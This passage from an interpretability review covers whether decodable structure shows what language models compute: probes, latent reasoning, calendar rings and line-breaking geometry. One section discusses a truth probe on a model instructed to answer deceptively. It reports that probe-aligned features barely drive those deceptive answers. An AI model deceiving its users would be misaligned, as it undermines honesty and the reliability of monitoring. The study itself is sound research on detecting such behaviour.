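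Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe, at layer 10, on both the original and the changed instructions, and labelled every changed example as 1. This probe did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable. That conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports, because a probe trained this way could succeed by detecting that the instruction does not match the movement, without measuring progress on the new task.

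The researchers tried to steer the robot by changing the first-layer activations to add 20% more progress, but the probes at later layers showed no difference, and the robot did not act as it would later in the task. The test covered one direction at one layer in five demonstrations, and the direction came from the probe that had not responded to the instruction. The model might still use some other estimate of progress.

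Even a probe trained with the right labels can detect something other than what those labels describe. Some researchers train probes on models that reason in writing, and infer from accurate predictions of the final answer that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this inference by training probes at the same positions to predict either the final answer or the candidate the model was about to mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In the model's conclusion, accuracy for the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before.

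Han and colleagues found the reverse in another model answering general-knowledge questions, where the probes predicted the final answer much better than the next mention. They could not identify the cause because the model, task and type of probe all differed. The first result still shows that a probe for the final answer may be detecting the next word.

### The origins of the distinction

Several years earlier, language model researchers were already distinguishing between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing.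 They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
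| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76% (11%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 percentage points, yet removing that information did not reduce the network's accuracy. The probe for named entities beat guessing by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered the network's accuracy by 11. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the network's accuracy fell, though six is too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

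The last row of the table is much weaker evidence of use than it looks, because removing grammatical role meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage. The phrase result is also limited. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, leaving only a copy in the final layer.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some models on tasks that required a property such as tense or the number of the subject, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

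### Search and scratchpads in hidden reasoning

Most language models that reason step by step write out their steps. A latent reasoning model instead computes several hidden vectors between the question and the answer. Because there are no written steps to inspect, researchers have tried to read the reasoning from the vectors.

One such model is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model turns the vector from its last layer into a word, which becomes its next input. Coconut uses the vector itself as the next input. Training starts with reasoning written in words and replaces it, one stage at a time, with hidden steps that use these vectors.

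Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on graph problems made of statements that link invented categories. The model has to find a path from a starting point, such as Alex, to the right category. They stopped the model after one or two hidden steps and made it continue in writing, to see what those steps contained. In one problem, four categories were one link from Alex. After one hidden step, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to *lempus*. After two, it gave 0.87 to *rorpus*, which is reached through *grimpus* rather than *lempus*. The model seemed to have kept several paths open and ruled some out later, so Hao and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a breadth-first search, which explores all paths one link at a time.

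*CODI* (2025) introduced a model that compresses written reasoning into six hidden vectors. The researchers translated each vector into words using the step that normally chooses the model's output. On arithmetic problems that the model answered correctly, they compared the five most likely words with the intermediate results in a reference solution. These matched 97.1% of the time for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. Later work described the vectors as a scratchpad for intermediate results. But when the researchers trained GPT-2 to write out only those results before answering, it scored 34.0%, compared with 43.7% for CODI, so the readable results did not account for all of CODI's performance.

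In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the search and scratchpad patterns come from the mechanisms that earlier researchers proposed. They trained both kinds of model from GPT-2, along with several controls. Their "pause" model went through the same training stages as Coconut but had fixed, learned vectors in place of the hidden steps, so it never fed its own last-layer vector back in. A "mixed" version of Coconut kept the feedback, but 30% of its training examples came from other stages. Another control learned only to reason in writing.

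On graph problems, Coconut reproduced the search pattern, in which the probability on correct paths rises and the spread over alternatives narrows with more hidden steps. The pause model showed the same pattern without any feedback. Mixed Coconut had the feedback but showed the opposite pattern, with probability starting high and falling at greater depth. The total probability on all candidates also closely followed the probability on the correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with a model that holds several competing paths at once.

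The scratchpad pattern was not specific to CODI either. Overall, the pause model's hidden positions matched the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. CODI's vectors alternate between readable results and apparently meaningless tokens, but Coconut and the model trained on written reasoning also showed some alternation. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the calculation less well soon after the first steps. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the alternation in CODI disappeared.

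These controls rule out feedback as the only source of the patterns. They do not prove that no search takes place, because the pause model might run some kind of search of its own. Hao and colleagues' method of taking readings also has a problem. According to *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), by Cui, Dai and colleagues, the original Coconut tends to jump straight to the final solution when stopped early, although its training should have taught it to write out the remaining steps. The probabilities after one or two hidden steps were therefore measured in a situation the model handles badly. Changing how the training examples were sampled largely fixed the jumping.

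### Opposite results from similar pictures

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the hidden steps and measured how many problems the models still solved:

| Model (from GPT-2) | Graph problems | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

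Coconut's hidden steps gave readable patterns on both tasks, showing candidate paths on the graph problems and intermediate results in arithmetic. Yet without the steps, the model could still solve the graph problems but failed almost completely at arithmetic. The version based on Llama behaved similarly, staying at 99.6% on graph problems and falling from 33.2% to 12.1% in arithmetic.

The patterns can look alike because the hidden steps receive information from the question in both tasks. What differs is whether the answer depends on those steps. To trace this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different question with a different answer, and then restored activations from the original run at chosen positions. They measured the recovery by

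1 − (difference from the original output after restoring) / (difference before restoring)

A value of 1 means the original output came back completely, and 0 means nothing changed. On graph problems, restoring the question positions brought back most of the original output, while restoring the hidden steps brought back almost none. So the model was working out the answer directly from the question. In arithmetic, restoring all of Coconut's or CODI's hidden steps brought back more of the original output than restoring any other set of positions, even though the input still contained the wrong question.

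The likely reason is that the arithmetic needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers allows, since each operation may depend on the result of the last. Feeding vectors back gives the model more passes. Hao and colleagues had already found evidence for this. A version of Coconut trained in the same stages but without hidden steps scored nearly as well as the full model on graph problems (95.5% against 97.0%) but much worse on arithmetic (21.6% against 34.1%). They suggested that computing capacity was not the bottleneck on the graph problems.

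The maps were also a poor guide to what the models used. On graph problems, a PCA plot of mixed Coconut's hidden vectors shows an almost perfectly separate cluster for each step, and step number accounts for 99.1% of the variance. Yet removing those steps lowered the model's score by only about 4 percentage points. For ordinary Coconut in arithmetic, step number accounts for only 25% of the variance, but removing the steps lowered the score by 28 points. Aswal and colleagues also removed separate parts of each vector in the arithmetic models. Removing the average for each step, which separates the clusters, did the least damage. Removing what remained after subtracting both the step average and the question average did the most.

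Removing the steps is an imperfect test, because it also changes the task the model faces. Mixed Coconut did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps, reaching 39.1%. It may have gone back to writing out its reasoning, since it had seen more examples from the early training stages and its score was close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written reasoning. The Llama version of Coconut is also puzzling, because it lost 21 points in arithmetic without its hidden steps, but restoring them after a change of question had almost no effect.

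The steps may also have influenced the answer even if removing them does no harm, since another part of the network may take over when they are gone. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in the hidden steps to which the model's error was most sensitive. On graph problems, about 12 of the 768 directions in Coconut accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. Removing these directions left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed the answer far more often than amplifying random directions did. The researchers conclude that use is a matter of degree. However, they amplified the directions up to a hundredfold, so the result shows that the hidden steps can alter the answer under extreme conditions but is only weak evidence of how much they normally contribute.

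This evidence comes from small models, each with six hidden steps and trained for a single task. It is still strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from a readable pattern, because the controls and removals used the same models and problems in which the patterns appeared.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

*Decodability is Not Causality*, the September 2026 study described earlier, gives figures for how far a truth probe's direction matches what the model uses. The model was Gemma-2-9B, with instructions to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". With the activations h written as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, the probe's reading is

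w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The researchers' first ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and their second used how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in fᵢ.

The two full rankings were only weakly correlated (0.10), and they shared only 12 of their top 100 features. At other cut-offs, the overlap was between 11% and 14%. Chance would have produced less than one shared feature in the top 100, so the probe had some relation to what the model used.

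Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and ablating random features reversed 1%. The model kept giving valid answers in all cases. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared features did, so someone who judged the interventions by the probe's reading would have picked the wrong features.

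The shared features predictably had the largest effect, because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the output. The small effect of the features aligned only with the probe is more informative. The size of the gap between the two groups is less certain. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features reversed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features reversed 8.5%.

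Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by w·dᵢ, which ignores how active they are. A feature can align well with the probe but rarely be active. When the researchers took activity into account by choosing 16 features for their contribution to the probe, intervening on them reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. The interventions did not make the model honest, however. Across 800 statements, ablating shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without improving accuracy.

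### Spatial information that models do use

Decodable structure sometimes does drive behaviour. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied how models that take images and text answer questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They placed objects on random backgrounds at each position of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the model's vector at the word for the object. For each object, they subtracted the average vector over all 16 positions from the vector at each position. They then averaged the results across objects to get one vector per position, which they call a spatial ID. Plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid.

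The researchers chose the positions themselves, so they could be confident that position caused the layout. They then copied activations between runs on a photograph and its mirror image to find where the models use this information. Copying the vectors for image patches changed the answer when done in early layers, and copying the vectors for the text changed it when done in later ones. Copying only the vectors for the words that name the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about position therefore seems to pass from the image into those words, and the models work out the answer from there.

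The researchers then changed the spatial IDs directly. In 11 models, they subtracted an object's ID and added one from the other side of the image, choosing whichever change was most likely to reverse the answer. In the median model, this reversed the preference between the right answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high figure for random vectors suggests that the added vectors were large enough to disrupt the models generally, so only the excess over 29.5% can be attributed to the IDs. Together with the copying experiment, that excess is good evidence that these models use the positions on the map.

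An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found something similar in models that only read text. One task gives a starting position and a list of movements and asks for the final position. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying in activations for different positions shifted the answers accordingly, most strongly at layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. Ablating features related to space reduced accuracy by 14.5%, while ablating other features had a negligible effect. The same ablation reduced accuracy by 29% in a task about which way someone is facing. However, the model was already close to chance on that task and a probe for direction explained none of the variation, so the result is too fragile to show that the model uses a representation of direction.

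Even successful steering leaves open where the information came from. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where objects were in relation to each other, and then asked again with a plain gray image in place of the photograph. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%:

| Question | Probe accuracy | Model with the photograph | Model with a gray image |
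|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The model clearly relied on the photograph for left and right. The main results of Kang and colleagues are also based on the left-right comparison, so the two studies support each other.

The probe did best on above and below, where the model did little better than chance. Amplifying the probed signal raised the model's accuracy from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by almost as much, 19 points instead of 21, when the model received the gray image instead of the photograph, so the improvement does not show that the model had unused knowledge of the photograph. Liao and colleagues attribute the signal to a habit of answering "above". But a fixed habit would not let a probe distinguish the two cases, so the probe must have picked up something that varies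 from question to question, perhaps the names of the objects, since a lamp, for example, is usually above a rug.

For depth, the model was right only 31% of the time with the photograph, and covering the photograph raised its accuracy to 45%. The model was using visual information about depth, but in a way that pushed it toward the wrong answer. A map coloured by depth might look sensible and not reveal this, since the activations do separate near from far.

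### Properties that barely show on a map

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a property because it hardly affects the map. The small network that learned an easy and a hard property, described earlier, computed both perfectly, although the hard one accounted for only about 5% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that more individual units responded to the easy property than to the hard one, and that even the units that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one. They report similar biases in transformers and image networks, as well as a bias towards properties that are common in the training data.

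Networks learn easy properties first, but that explains only part of the imbalance. A hard property can also take several forms that do not convert into one another. XOR again provides a small example. Two hidden units could detect the two ways in which the inputs can differ, and the output would be their sum. Or one unit could detect that at least one input is on and the other that both are, and the output would be the difference between them:

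| Input (x₁, x₂) | Units that detect each way of differing | Units that detect "at least one" and "both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The units in the second column represent (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically, and those in the third column do the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each design loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can turn one representation into the other. A large network can contain many such variants, which spread the variance of the hard property so thinly over many directions that each has little of it. An easy, linear property has essentially one natural form, so its variance adds up in the same direction.

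This also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both the easy and the hard property with networks trained on just one. By a standard measure of similarity, the networks that computed both were much like those that computed only the easy property and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard property were not especially similar even to each other. Two maps may therefore match because the networks compute the same simple properties, while the rest of what they compute is quite different.

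Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme example. Someone without the key would see no meaningful pattern in the intermediate values, yet decrypting the final value gives the correct answer. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, but the example shows that a computation can depend entirely on values that look like noise.

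A researcher who suspects that a network uses a faint property should therefore train a probe on labels for that property and judge the probe by its accuracy, not by the share of variance it captures. If the probe is accurate, ablating its directions shows whether the output depends on them. In the small network, this kind of test would have immediately found the hard property, which was not visible in the plot. But the researcher must already have the property in mind, and someone looking at a map tends to notice the properties that vary most.

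## Whether the shape of a representation reveals the algorithm

A network can use a structure without computing in the way its shape suggests. The best-studied example is the ring of months. Word statistics alone can produce it, but a network could also use the ring for calendar arithmetic. Suppose month number m sits at an angle of 30m degrees. August is then at 240°, and adding six months means turning another 180°, to 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, where February is. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something similar, known as the "clock" method, so it was reasonable to suspect that large language models do too.

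### How researchers found the rings and tested them

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for representations that need more than one dimension, starting from sparse autoencoders. Because a sparse autoencoder is penalised for every direction it activates, it tends to describe points on a ring using many similar directions spread around the ring rather than two coordinates. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA.

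The researchers inspected about 500 of 1,000 groups from GPT-2 and about 2,000 of 2,700 from Mistral 7B. In both models, days and months formed rings in calendar order, and in GPT-2 the years of the twentieth century did too. The researchers picked the components that showed the rings best, usually the second and third. They also scored every GPT-2 group on how poorly it splits into simpler parts. The three rings ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000, so the evidence for them is not only visual.

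To test whether models use the rings, the researchers wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the rings but cannot do the arithmetic, so a ring is not a sign that a model can calculate with dates.

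For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the vector at the starting day. They trained a probe to map the activations for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle. They moved the activations to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the ring's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the ring, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

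These experiments established that the ring alone carries enough information for later layers to determine the starting day, but not how those layers use it. The seven points on the ring are also seven distinguishable codes, so a network that looked up each code in a table would respond to the intervention in the same way as one that rotated points around the ring.

The evidence for rotation was weaker. Engels and colleagues took the activations in a late layer of Mistral and subtracted whatever the starting day and the duration could each explain alone, and what remained formed a clear ring of answers. They suggested that the model may produce its answer by the clock method or a related one.

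### How Llama adds six months to August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models in the earlier study. It found that the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

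The researchers first located the addition. A transformer layer consists mainly of attention, which copies information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of hidden units that processes each token's vector separately. They trained a search procedure to find a small set of directions in which patching changes just one quantity, such as the starting month. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, they could change the starting point or the number of steps separately, and the model gave the matching answer 93% to 99% of the time on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, they could no longer change either input cleanly, but they could change the result, so the MLP had apparently combined the two inputs.

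No ring of answers was visible at that point. Probes found the ring of months at the word for the starting month throughout the model, but they found no reliable ring at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is only weak evidence against rotation, because the probes searched only the top five principal components and could have missed a ring with little variance.

Swapping activations between tasks gave much stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, such swaps worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. They also copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to output 14. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected number, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114.

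The swaps also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers when copied into an addition problem. A model that had only rotated around a twelve-step circle could not have distinguished them, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle. When the model got a month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

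### The circles Llama adds with

Llama does use circles for the addition, but they belong to the decimal system rather than the calendar. Probes trained on ordinary sums could read a total's position on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The position of a total n on a circle with T steps is the angle 360° × n/T, ignoring full turns:

| Steps in the circle | Position of 2 | Position of 14 |
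|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |
| 12 (the calendar) | 60° | 60° |

Circles of 5, 10 and 20 steps separate the two totals, whereas the calendar circle merges them.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues set the activations to the circle positions for a chosen total. On average, the model then favoured the corresponding month, day or hour, even though the probes had been trained only on ordinary sums. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "Three months after January". These directions alone therefore do not fully control the answer.

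They also identified 28 units in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its units, that write to the directions holding the result. Each unit multiplies two readings of its input. In one unit, during the hours task, the first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. When both are active, the total also leaves a remainder of 1. The outputs of units that share a circle add up to an arrow pointing at the total's position on that circle.

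Feucht and colleagues set these 28 units to zero, and in a separate test set every other unit in that MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 units | With only the 28 units | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

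The 28 units account for most of this MLP's contribution to performance on these tasks. But accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation, which would make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January". When Llama was asked to add up to 24 months, it was right every time the starting month's number plus the months added came to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the total was higher. Larger totals tend to come from longer durations, which may be harder for other reasons. But even when the durations were no longer than one full cycle, most errors came from questions that passed the end of the year, week or day.

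### Which of the earlier claims survive

| Earlier claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Days and months form rings | Confirmed in Llama-3.1-8B, at the word for the starting day or month |
| Later layers can read the starting day or month from the ring | Compatible with the new results, since the model must identify August before it can add 8 |
| The calendar ring is the basic unit of computation in these tasks | Wrong for the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses decimal circles |
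| The model may add by the clock method or a relative, using the calendar ring | Wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, and not retested in Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B |

The ring of answers that Engels and colleagues found late in Mistral is consistent with the newer account. Llama also has such a ring in its late layers, but there it holds the answer to an addition that the model has already done by other means.

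Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into February, so that step might still involve the calendar ring. They also tested only forward addition, not questions such as "four months before July".

Their evidence is less consistent for weekdays than for months. The swaps between tasks made most sense if Monday counted as 5, but setting positions on the circles worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, and say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. The ablations don't depend on the numbering, so they are better evidence that the model uses the addition units for weekdays.

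In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) ran a less specific test on three models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. Changing the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while pushing the last token towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third. Mistral therefore also seems to switch from processing the question to forming an answer, but it would do so whether it calculated the answer by rotation or by adding in base 10.

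### Steering along the ring

The answer ring in Llama's late layers still strongly influences the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied it at layer 28 of the same model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. For each day, they averaged the activations over all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They call this curve an activation manifold.

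They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, for instance, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs also form a ring. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

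The researchers then steered from one day to another in two ways. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations for the two days, and t runs from 0 to 1, ordinary steering follows the straight line

(1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

Manifold steering moves along the curve instead. If s(u) is the point at position u on the curve, and the two days are at positions u₀ and u₁, the path is

s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Moving the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Moving them in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and words that are not days sometimes became more likely than any single day. On a perfect ring, Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. That point is far from all seven days, and the model would rarely produce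 such activations on its own.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would move the output smoothly from one day to the next, without requiring those activations to stay near the activation curve. The paths they found still followed the curve's shape. Results were similar for months, letters and ages.

*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind both this study and the one on addition, calls the match striking because the two shapes need not have aligned. The match is less surprising so late in the model, where only a few layers remain to turn the activations into an output. The comparison with straight-line steering is more informative because it gives good evidence that the curve is a better guide than a straight line for changing the answer, and that a straight-line intervention may fail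 because it creates unnatural activations rather than because the model doesn't use the concept.

None of this shows how the model reached its answer. Layer 28 comes ten layers after the addition, and by then a rotation, a base-10 sum or a lookup table could each have put the answer on the same ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, moving along the weekday ring changes the answer smoothly, even though the model does the addition with decimal circles.

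### The spaces between the days

A smooth curve through the points for the seven days of the week also suggests that the positions between them mean something, such as a time between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered around the ring at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, in line with the manifold steering results. The steps were smaller but still present when the researchers excluded the names of days from the output, so they do not come only from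 the model having a separate word for each day.

Times of day shifted the activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations for Wednesday along the ring. This hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving them the same distance in a direction off the ring that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly in directions off the ring.

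Gupta and colleagues also checked weekdays in nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, and the activations still formed seven clusters. The curve between the clusters comes from the fitting procedure, and there is little sign that the model uses it. The clusters do not identify the algorithm, because seven separate states are compatible with both a network that converts each day to a number and one that rotates by whole days.

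### A curve that attention heads rotate

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curved representation in another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also identified the parts of the network that compute with it. They studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, with no direct information about how many characters each contains. To place a line break correctly, it has to track how many characters are on the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

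The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a spiral staircase, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, and from that result alone, someone could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

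A curve can keep 150 neighbouring counts distinct without the very long vectors that a line would need at its far end. A second advantage is that a model can rotate the curve to compare two counts.

The comparison happens in a layer's attention heads. Each head computes one vector from the current token and another from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the earlier tokens where their dot product is largest. The current token carries the count so far, i, and the token for the previous line break carries the line width, k.

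A simplified version with a single circle shows why rotation helps. Put each count at an angle of 2° per character, and let the head rotate the current count by a further 10°. The product is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The product is largest when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide. If the counts were on a straight line, the product would be proportional to the number of characters filled times the line width. A line with 60 of its 120 characters filled would score 7,200, and a line with 45 of its 50 filled would score only 2,250, although the second is much closer to its end.

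Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the model's weights. What they call boundary heads line up each count with a slightly larger line width, while a random head in the same layer does not. Several boundary heads use different offsets. One alone would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but together they distinguish the two.

In later layers, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In 91% of comparisons on real activations, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't.

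### Tests of the line-breaking mechanism

The interventions support this account. When the researchers ablated the directions that hold the character count, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. They also ran a more precise test on a single prompt, in which the line had reached 42 of 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the average activations for a count of 42 with those for other counts changed whether the model started a new line, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve.

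Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make, a test that the curve alone would not have suggested. Some of the heads involved normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt it more.

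The comparison with months shows that the earlier evidence for rotation did not identify a mechanism that performs it. In Claude, the researchers found weights that rotate the curve. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues examined the units that do the addition and found that they operate on decimal circles instead.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They made more progress by tracing which learned features influenced which others on a single prompt, and then looking for geometry such as the curve. Their explanation is incomplete because they did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and because the flat boundary does not fully explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

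### The counting curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters, trained probes for the character count at every layer, and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due:

| Model | Best probe R² | Line breaks predicted |
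|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12% to 20%, depending on size |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 78% |

In most of the stronger models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve, so the shape is not unique to Claude. The signal was usually clearest a few layers later than in Claude. But probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model uses the information, as in the earlier tests on BERT. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², yet the larger one predicts far more of the line breaks.

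T-Tech describes the probe results as correlational and did not test whether these models have boundary heads. Such a test would also be difficult with this data because every line had the same maximum width. The number of characters used and the number remaining therefore always changed together, so a probe trained to detect one could be detecting the other. Claude's boundary heads compare the character count with the line width, so finding the same mechanism in an open model would require text with lines of different widths.

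## Pictures of what activates a single unit

The maps described so far place many inputs according to the activations of a whole layer. Other pictures show an input that strongly excites a single unit. The input may be a photograph from a collection or an image that a program builds to excite the unit. Building such an image is called activation maximisation.

Both kinds of picture give evidence about what in the input activates the unit, but not about how the unit affects the network's output. In the XOR network, if each input can range from 0 to 1, the input (1, 1) most excites both h₁ and h₂, so the two units have the same picture. But the output is h₁ − 2h₂, so h₁ raises it and h₂ lowers it.

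### How a program builds the image

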